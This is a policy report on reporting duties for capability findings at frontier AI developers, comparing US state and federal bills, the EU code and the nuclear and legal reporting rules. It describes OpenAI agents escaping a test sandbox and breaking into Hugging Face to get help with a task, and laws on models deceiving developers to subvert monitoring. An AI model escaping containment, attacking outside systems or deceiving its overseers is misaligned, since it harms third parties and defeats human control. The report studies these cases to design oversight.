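# Which AI developer staff must report capability findings, and how broad the duty should be

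## What is a capability finding, and why does it matter who has to report it?

A capability finding is evidence about what an AI model can do that comes from inside the company developing it, or from people who test the model for that company. It may come from a planned test, or an engineer may notice it by chance while using the model for something else. The most important companies here are frontier developers, the few that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators need a more precise threshold than "most capable", and several have based it on computing power. California's 2025 frontier AI act, SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, shows that later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

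Governments want capability findings because they have to make policy for a technology that changes faster than they can study it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an evidence dilemma, because officials may entrench bad policy if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. Much of the expertise that would ease the dilemma belongs to particular people inside AI companies. It matters who has to report because a company can pass on only what one of those people has noticed and told somebody about.

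Findings usually come from capability evaluations, which are planned tests of whether a model can do a given kind of task, such as finding software flaws or helping with weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes evaluations as structured tests in a given domain, followed by analysis of the results. A recent case shows that this analysis matters.

### One finding from 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In the spring of 2026, the institute gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced on 7 April, ten attempts. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s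 cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of the ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Those numbers are the finding, but the test conditions limit what they show. The testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real one. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside them, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure is poor evidence of whether it can attack industrial systems.

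The public knows this because the tester was a government institute that chose to publish. A developer's own team could run the same kind of simulation, get the same result and keep it private.

### Findings, incidents and risk assessments

An incident is something that has happened, such as harm, theft or loss of control. A single episode can produce both an incident and a capability finding. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a capability evaluation.

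A risk assessment is a judgement. Whoever makes it starts from findings and past incidents and then adds matters that neither contains: who will have access to the model, how good the safeguards are, how well the likely targets can defend themselves. People can agree on a finding and part ways here. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overhyped* describes such a quarrel. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to justify an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no cyber catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's launch. Neither side has to dispute the three attempts out of ten. (GPT-5.5 later got exactly the same score on The Last Ones.)

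If a rule requires only risk assessments, the government receives the developer's conclusions but not the test results behind them, so officials who would have interpreted those results differently never see them.

The line between a finding and an incident is not always clear. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if it led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near misses. The paper describes whether to count harm that never happened as an open question. In California, if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, that can be a reportable incident in ordinary use but not in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

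Specialists blur the categories too. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists risk assessments, incidents and dangerous capabilities separately among the things developers might report. But it puts safety test results under risk assessments, and its cybersecurity appendix treats a model's discovery of a new software flaw as an incident, even if nobody has exploited the flaw.

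### Why staff know first

Developers test a model many times before they release it, and they keep changing it between tests. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had finished, in three out of ten. There had been no new product announcement to alert outsiders. The institute concluded that capability can jump without a new release.

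Staff also use models in their own work, sometimes long before customers can. This shows them how a model performs on real tasks over days and weeks, which a short test may not reveal.

Insiders also see the raw results. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the research non-profit METR, lists what evaluators should have under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This may include a model's internal activations, its written reasoning, and versions with most of the safeguards off, and the code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. The list seems a fair description of what insiders already have. A developer willing to spend more on testing than the institute did would probably also see better performance. The institute capped each attempt on its network simulations at 100 million tokens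 (the word fragments in which models read and write), and performance was still improving at the cap.

Informal knowledge is the hardest to capture. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that researchers working on frontier systems are often among the first to spot new capabilities and early warning signs. They offered no data for this, but it is probably true. The closest figure comes from a study of failures in commercial generative AI services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, which found that people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of the failures. Those were faults in running products, so the figure only indirectly supports the idea that staff notice what formal instruments miss.

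Staff have a head start in finding a model's capabilities, but once the model is public, users and independent researchers find things that the developer never tested for. That head start is most useful to the people who would have to patch software or prepare a defence. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is based on this point. It calls for a central "coordinator" in the US government to receive evidence from "finders" inside and outside companies and pass the noteworthy reports to "defenders", to give them as much time as possible.

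### The early case for telling governments

Much of the basic argument dates from 2024, before California had passed SB 53. Kolt and colleagues gave reporting three goals.

The first goal was awareness of risk. The AI Incident Database already held more than 2,000 reports, but they concerned tangible harms from systems in use, and nobody was systematically collecting reports of anticipated dangers or near misses. The second goal was better industry practice. A developer that has to show its test results to outsiders will find it harder to cut corners, and one that learns of a new capability elsewhere can revise its own safety policy. The third goal was to inform regulators, who cannot sensibly set rules for systems they know little about. If a report described a new biological or cyber capability, for example, national security specialists could propose further tests.

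These goals call for different audiences. Awareness and better practice require information to circulate among competitors, while regulators can act on a confidential report. Kolt and colleagues proposed that details of how a developer builds its models go only to government. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports of their own.

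They acknowledged that reports could leak trade secrets, damage reputations, create legal liability or give criminals useful information, and that the agency receiving them might lack the capacity to use them. The objection most relevant to capability findings is that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

Wasil and colleagues, writing a few months later, started from emergencies rather than regulation. In one of their scenarios, employees at a developer believe that a new system threatens national security but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The main proposal was for government officials to interview researchers at the top three to five developers regularly, perhaps every month. Researchers would then not have to decide whether an observation is important enough to report, because the official would ask.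 The drawbacks are that the official must know what to ask, and that something a researcher notices the day after an interview might go unreported until the next one, a month later. The paper also recommended a hotline with trained staff, which would partly fill that gap.

### Duty and protection

A reporting duty legally requires someone to pass information on and penalizes them if they don't, while whistleblower protection makes it illegal to punish someone who chooses to speak. Public discussion often confuses the two, and SB 53 contains both. Kodama and Chen explain that the developer must report certain serious incidents to the state, and that a large developer that fails to do so faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Employees who work on risk may take evidence of a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General or to federal authorities, and the developer may not retaliate.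 This protection does not require employees to report anything.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would likewise protect current and former employees and contractors who report, without requiring anyone to do so. It was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

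Even a law that protects whistleblowers can fail to cover capability findings. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts part of their complaint, which was that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. A model's ability to take over a simulated network, for example, breaks no law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection under an ordinary whistleblower statute.

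Legislators must also decide whether the duty to report binds the company or individuals. If it binds the company, the company is penalized for failing to report and chooses who reports on its behalf. A finding can then go unreported by accident, because an engineer thinks it unremarkable and never mentions it to the official who files the reports. A personal duty applies to the engineer directly. But an engineer who may have seen only part of the evidence must then judge its importance, and one who fears punishment may well report everything.

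### What any rule has to settle

An important result can go unreported in a team's chat channel because it fits no category in a rule that is too narrow, or reach a government office on time but buried among many unimportant ones because the rule is too broad. Six choices determine where a rule falls between these failures.

1. Who reports. It could be the company through one designated official, the holders of certain jobs, or anyone who sees the evidence.

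2. What counts. Lists age badly. The 2024 list by Kolt and colleagues includes indications that a model can engage in long-term planning, and every model that gets halfway through a 32-step network attack would now qualify. A rule therefore needs some test of importance, which lawyers call materiality, as well as a list of subjects.

3. How sure one must be. Three successes in ten attempts plainly show an ability. One success in a hundred is harder, and so is a transcript that an engineer half remembers. SB 53 already uses two standards for employees who choose to speak: "reasonable cause to believe" for going to the authorities, and the easier "good faith" for a large developer's anonymous internal channel.

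4. To whom. Kolt and colleagues wanted a government recipient that could keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and stay impartial, and they doubted that one agency would suit every subject. Anonymity and onward sharing belong here too. In other fields, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), some systems accept anonymous or confidential reports, and summaries may go to enforcement agencies, to industry or to the public.

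5. How fast. A deadline can run from a date, such as a set number of days before release, or from the moment a model crosses a capability threshold, which is harder to define. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two models have since beaten that trend. Under a quarterly schedule, a finding from the first week of the quarter could arrive about three months old, well over half of one doubling.

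6. With what penalty, and for what. A fine for silence does nothing about a developer that never ran the test, and Wasil and colleagues pointed out that the US executive order then in force required developers to share test results but not to test. Leniency is the other instrument. US aviation authorities offer limited immunity from enforcement to encourage people to report safety problems, and Kolt and colleagues proposed a similar safe harbour from liability for AI developers that report.

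## What must developers report today, and do capability findings count?

Frontier developers already have reporting duties in California and the European Union, and will have them in New York and Illinois from January 2027. Very few of these duties apply to capability findings as such. The state laws require developers to report incidents, mostly ones in which somebody has already been hurt. State officials receive test results later and in summary, after the developer has worked them into a risk assessment. The EU comes closer to requiring reports of capability findings, because developers that follow its code of practice describe a model's capabilities to the regulator when they release it. A bill put forward in Congress in June 2026 would go further and require some dangerous capabilities to be reported within a week.

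### One definition in three states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, and all three give the same meaning to "critical safety incident", the event that a developer must report. The list in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has four items:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
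2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm. The second requires enormous harm, because "catastrophic risk" is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or release of a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

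The incident must also happen in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. Many cyber findings would fall outside this definition. It would cover a model that attacked a power grid by itself and did enough damage, but apparently not one that coached a human through the same attack, because the clause on expert help does not mention cyber weapons.

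New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat both definitions almost word for word.

California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that incident reports help the state respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" in models that may threaten the public, and New York's act has nearly the same sentence. But discovering a capability fits none of the four categories. When Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. If Anthropic's own staff had obtained that result, no state would have required an incident report.

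### Deadlines and penalties

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident duty | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably | learns enough to believe reasonably that an incident has occurred |
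| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

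Of the three incident duties, only California's was in force in 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), she signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, and it delayed enforcement to January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, can be read as starting every duty in 2028, but the act applies that later date to published safety frameworks and independent audits, and its section on incidents has no separate start date.

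The difference between California's "discovers" and New York's "reasonably believes" may matter more than the difference between their deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed copying California's law, which the article reads as requiring a report only once an incident has definitely taken place. Legislators held out for reasonable belief and 72 hours. A developer investigating whether its model deceived it could take weeks to reach a firm conclusion. Under California's wording, it could fairly argue that the 15 days do not start until then, and it controls the pace of the investigation.

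Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train a model above the 10^26 threshold, fail to report an incident and face no fine under these clauses.

The reports can also contain very little detail. On California's form, developers give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. New York and Illinois ask for the same information.

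### Where test results surface

State officials can learn about capabilities from two other documents, and both start from the developer's risk assessments.

The first is the transparency report that a developer publishes when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security or public safety. The laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and exclude access given mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a new model internally for months before it has to publish this report.

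The second document is meant for that situation. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer may set another "reasonable schedule" in writing. New York and Illinois impose the same duty, but developers there need the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

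How much this reveals depends a lot on the developer. SB 53 does not define "internal use", so it is unclear whether running a model in a test environment counts. The duty also covers "any assessment", so a developer with no assessment has nothing to summarize. There is some protection against that, because a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses internal-use risk, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework, but the developer writes the framework itself. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, companies have a reason to do it less rigorously or skip it.

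Suppose an evaluation team finds that an unreleased model can do most of a skilled attacker's work. California would learn of the result if the company treated it as bearing on catastrophic risk from internal use, wrote an assessment and mentioned the result in the summary. Because the statute's definition leaves out help to human attackers, the company could decide at the first step that the result was not relevant.

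### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold one-tenth as high as the American one. Kodama and Chen explain that it applies to any company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The act calls these models general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, keep them secure, and report serious incidents.

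The act leaves most of the detail to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies and may receive more requests for information. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

The code's most important addition for capability findings is the model report, which describes the model, including its capabilities, and sets out the risk assessment and safeguards. A signatory must give the report to the AI Office by the time it puts a new model on the EU market, and must revise it if later evidence undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Among the rules already in force, this is the closest to a duty to report capability findings. The code's list of subjects is broader than California's in some respects. It includes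 cyber offence, whether or not the model acts alone, and harmful manipulation.

The model report's weakness is that, like the American transparency report, it is tied to release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which is when staff have their head start.

The code's incident rules require much more than the state laws do. Kodama and Chen list four deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer must then report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must analyse the root cause and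 describe the chain of events, so an official could learn a good deal from them about what a model had done and how. However, developers have to file them only after a serious incident has occurred.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

The July 2026 breach is a good test of the state laws because most people would assume they covered it. OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could attack computer systems. Researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a powerful unreleased model escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get help with the test. As far as anyone outside could tell, no human had told them to. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed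 five days later that its agents were responsible.

Arnold and Llerena, writing that month, compared these facts with the shared definition and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Three of the four categories did not apply because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Agents that leave a sealed environment and attack an uninvolved company seem a very clear example of loss of control, but that category, the third, also requires death or bodily injury.

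That leaves the deception category, which Arnold and Llerena break into three elements.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. One can call that deception or the use of every available means to solve their assigned task. The public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, so a fuller record could settle whether this element is met.

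**The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** The breach began during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure cyber skills on set tasks in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company. They think this element is arguably met, and it is probably the easiest of the three to meet.

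They consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest requirement to satisfy. Most improvements in a model increase the possible consequences of its actions, and a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Arnold and Llerena may concede too much on the last element. The statute's test is whether the model's conduct demonstrates increased risk, not how much damage it did. In one episode, the agents carried out an autonomous cyberattack and evaded the developer's control, which are two of the three routes to catastrophe named in the definition. A state attorney general could make a respectable case that the episode had to be reported, but OpenAI's lawyers could make a respectable case that it did not. A developer that must settle three contested points before it knows whether to file a report will often decide that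 it need not. Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that some of these questions cannot be answered without the information that a report is supposed to provide.

Their analysis covers all three state laws, although only California's was in force at the time. If the breach did qualify, California would have required OpenAI to report it within 15 days of discovery. OpenAI had discovered it by 21 July, when it made its public statement, so the report would have been due by 5 August at the latest. New York's rule would have required a report by 24 July at the latest. In either state, the form would probably have added little to what OpenAI had already volunteered. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still wanted to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before.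 No state requires developers to answer those questions in an incident report.

The European code fits the facts better, because its five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches does not require an injury. It is debatable whether the code applied, because the exclusion for models in development might cover the unreleased model, though it would be harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission was also not due to begin enforcement until the following month.

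The breach also shows that the state laws have little to do with capability. If the sandbox had held and the agents had shown the same skill on the tasks inside it, OpenAI's staff would have learned much the same thing about what the models could do to a real network, but there would have been no incident that the laws might require OpenAI to report.

### A bill that covers capabilities

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is the bill that comes closest to requiring developers to report capability findings. Representative Moran introduced it in June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. The Secretary of Commerce would use capability thresholds or other measures to decide which models and developers it covers. A covered developer would have to report within seven days of the date it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred, or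 sooner if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

Despite the bill's title, three of its categories concern what a model can do:

- capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", has shown the ability to materially accelerate or automate advanced AI research;
- capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate the development, acquisition or use of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons by people who would otherwise lack the means.

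Each category also has a condition about serious risks to national security or public safety, and phrases such as "materially enable" are difficult to apply. But no one has to be hurt for a category to apply. If Anthropic's own staff had obtained the Mythos Preview result, the company would have had to consider whether the first category applied, and it could have been fined for refusing to do so. The maximum fine is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

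The remaining categories are also broad. They include attempts by a model to evade oversight or obtain unauthorized access, credible attempts to steal model weights, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. The Secretary could add more categories by regulation. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face breach as unauthorized access. The bill excludes behaviour seen in tests only if a test designed to elicit it was the sole cause, the model was not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment.

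Two drafting problems could weaken the capability categories. One is the phrase "when unprompted" in the category for AI research. Engineers normally learn that a model can do research by asking it to do some. Read literally, the condition would exclude planned evaluations of research skill and most everyday use inside the company, even though the evidence is likely to appear there. The cyber and weapons categories have no such condition.

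The other is that the seven-day deadline depends on activity that "has occurred". That suits a theft or an escape, which happens on a particular day, but a capability may emerge gradually over several checkpoints and become obvious only when somebody runs the right test. The bill partly addresses this. It calls for the date or approximate period in which the developer discovered the information, and directs the Secretary to allow early reports with incomplete facts. It doesn't specify whether the seven days run from the first surprising result or from the meeting at which the company accepts that result.

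The published text, dated 23 June 2026, still has a blank where the bill number would go.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the second federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It has more sponsors than the first and covers much more ground. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they had released in June, and Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as legislative text for one part of that draft. The draft would have given developers 15 days to report an incident, while the bill would give them 72 hours. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

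The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the four categories of critical safety incident but removes the words about death and injury from two of them, so any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights would count, as would any loss of control. The deception category is the same as in the state laws, and the remaining category still requires harm from a catastrophic risk. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. The fine of up to $1 million per violation per day would apply to every frontier developer, which would close the gap for companies with little revenue.

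On the most natural reading of the bill, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach as a loss of control. But the bill does not define that term, and Arnold and Llerena count it among the hard-to-define concepts that existing laws rely on too much. OpenAI might have argued that it never lost control because it could have shut the agents down at any time. A one-sentence definition that covered escape from a test environment would remove most of the doubt.

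The bill also closes the gap in the definition of catastrophic risk. Its weapons clause includes cyber weapons and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that "is not publicly available". A finding that a model can help human hackers would therefore belong in a risk assessment.

But the finding would not trigger a 72-hour report, because none of the four categories is a capability. The bill has three slower routes by which test results could reach the government.

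The first is the transparency report at release, which would cover risk assessments and their results. A developer that released a model confidentially for security reasons could delay publication, as long as it sent the report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the time of release. This would be useful when a company first offers a model with strong cyber skills to a few chosen customers.

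The second is a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, due at least every three months unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule. It resembles California's, but "large" here means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years.

The third has no equivalent in the state laws. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to assess it continually. The organization would have to send the government a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that new information, "emergent model capabilities" or changes to a model had made its earlier favourable assessment invalid. It would have access to the developer's records and staff "upon request", so it would have to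 know what to ask for. If an engineer noticed something odd, nothing in this part of the bill would require the engineer or the company to tell the organization.

If passed, the FRONTIER Act could also remove existing duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets. Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, defended uniform federal standards in an announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. For incident reports, replacing state rules with federal ones looks like an improvement, since the federal triggers are broader than the states'. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal,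 but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

### The duty falls on the company

All of these laws and bills put the duty to report on the developer. SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act require "a frontier developer" to report incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act puts the duty on a "covered model developer", and the EU puts it on the company that provides the model or has signed the code. New York and Illinois define a "person" broadly enough to include an individual, but an individual would have to train a frontier model to count as a frontier developer.

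A few provisions concern particular people. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would have large developers name three points of contact, whose duties include receiving official inquiries. These contacts would not have to look for findings, and nobody would have to report findings to them. Illinois's auditors must examine whether a developer has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its obligations. This might lead a company to appoint somebody suitable, but the act doesn't specify what that person must be told. California and Illinois also have a category of "covered employee", but only for whistleblower protection.

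The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to imposing a duty on individuals. It would allow the Secretary of Commerce to subpoena "any person" to testify when checking compliance or investigating a violation. The Secretary could then compel an evaluator to describe a test result, but only after an official suspected there was something to ask about.

None of the American texts specifies which staff must report a finding, whether internally or externally, and Kodama and Chen describe no such duty in the European code. Yet the American deadlines all start when the developer "discovers", "learns" or "knows" something, and the texts do not specify whose knowledge counts.

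## Should the duty fall on the company, on individual staff, or on both?

The duty should probably fall on both, but in different forms. A company is better placed than any one employee to investigate a finding and write a report that officials can use. A named senior person should be personally answerable if the company never sends that report. The law should require ordinary staff only to tell someone inside the company. Nuclear suppliers, lawyers and auditors have worked under roughly similar rules for decades, although there is fairly little experimental evidence that a duty to report makes people speak up.

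### The case for binding only the company

The American laws and bills put the duty on the developer, and there are good reasons to do so. An engineer who sees a model complete a network attack may not know that colleagues ran the same task fifty times without success, or that someone had left a password in the test environment. The company can check these things and then send one considered report. If everyone who saw the transcript had a personal duty to report, the government might receive a dozen reports and have to work out that they all described the same result.

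The company is also the clear party to penalize. Its management, rather than any ordinary employee, controls how thoroughly it tests a model and when it releases one. A regulator that fines the company also doesn't have to work out who said what to whom.

An employee with a personal duty to report could face a penalty from the state for staying silent and a lawsuit from the employer for speaking. Employees would not face that choice if only the company had to report. The lawsuit is a realistic threat because AI companies can require staff to sign broad nondisclosure agreements. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before SB 53 passed, points out that such an agreement can deter people even when a court might refuse to enforce it.

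### The case for a personal duty

The main weakness of a company duty is that a company can avoid learning what it would have to report. A manager can tell a team to stop testing once the results are good enough for a launch, or discuss an awkward result only in person. Executives can then say, perhaps honestly, that the company discovered nothing. A duty on individual staff makes this harder to arrange, because each person who kept quiet would have broken the law.

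Company fines may also be too small to deter violations. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face it. A personal penalty is harder for staff to ignore, especially if it affects their right to work in a profession, because an employer can reimburse a fine but can't restore a licence.

A duty may also make speaking up look less disloyal, because an employee who has to report a damaging result can say the law required it. This matters more for capability findings than for ordinary fraud, because a test result that delays a launch costs shareholders money. *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, a law review article, argues that American whistleblower protection is strongest when the report helps shareholders, as with embezzlement, and that employees are more exposed when they object to something profitable.

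Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments on how people react to colleagues who raise moral objections. They argue that people expect those with legitimate power to object to questionable practices and those without it to comply. Objecting made people seem less warm, but the effect was smaller for powerful people, and this difference depended on whether the objector had met observers' expectations. The social penalties they describe include insults, pressure and unfriendly behaviour. If expectations cause this hostility, a legal duty might reduce it by making reporting part of a junior employee's job. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments varied power, not legal duties. It is safer to infer that senior staff will find reporting easier.

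### Nuclear suppliers

The US nuclear rule 10 CFR Part 21 is the clearest example of a personal duty to report a technical problem to a government. It implements a 1974 statute and binds directors and "responsible officers" of firms that build, own, operate or supply parts for licensed nuclear facilities. A responsible officer is a president, vice-president or other person with executive authority over the regulated work.

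The central provision of eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977) requires a director or officer to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on obtaining "information reasonably indicating" a defect or a failure to comply. A defect is, roughly, a departure from technical requirements that could create a substantial safety hazard. The NRC must receive notice within two days, preferably by fax, and a written report within 30 days. A director or officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to give notice faces a civil penalty, and wilful violations can bring criminal sanctions.

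The firm must also have procedures for evaluating possible defects within 60 days of discovery, and must send the NRC an interim report if it needs longer. It must make sure a director or responsible officer knows within five working days of finishing an evaluation that confirms a problem. The officer may ask somebody else to send the notice but remains responsible for it.

These provisions address several worries about personal duties. The firm investigates before the officer has to act. An officer who knows that the NRC already has written notice need not send another, which reduces duplicate reports. Ordinary engineers may contact the NRC but have no personal duty to do so. The NRC still accepts collect calls from people who want to discuss a safety problem.

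The rule's definition of "discovery" would work badly at an AI developer. The 60 days start only at discovery, which the rule defines as the completion of the documentation that first identifies the problem. A nuclear supplier works to written specifications and keeps formal records of departures from them, but an AI team might discuss a surprising transcript for weeks before anyone writes a document about it.

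### Lawyers

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to create a different kind of personal duty. The SEC did so in a rule, 17 CFR Part 205. When it proposed the rule, it said one aim was to stop lawyers working for public companies from ignoring evidence of wrongdoing.

The rule binds lawyers who represent a public company before the SEC or advise on documents that the company will file there. Under the text published by the SEC (2012), a lawyer who "becomes aware of evidence of a material violation" by the company or its staff "shall report such evidence to the issuer's chief legal officer". The lawyer may instead tell both the chief legal officer and the chief executive. "Material violation" covers breaches of securities law, breaches of fiduciary duty and similar violations. The evidence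 must be credible, and strong enough that it would be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation was likely.

The chief legal officer must then look into the matter and either tell the lawyer why there was no violation or act on the violation and report back. If the response is inadequate or too slow, the lawyer must go to the board's audit committee, to another committee of independent directors, or to the full board. The lawyer has no duty to report further, but may tell the SEC, without the company's consent, to prevent or repair substantial financial injury. A lawyer who breaks the rule faces civil penalties under securities law, and the SEC can censure lawyers or bar them from practising before it.

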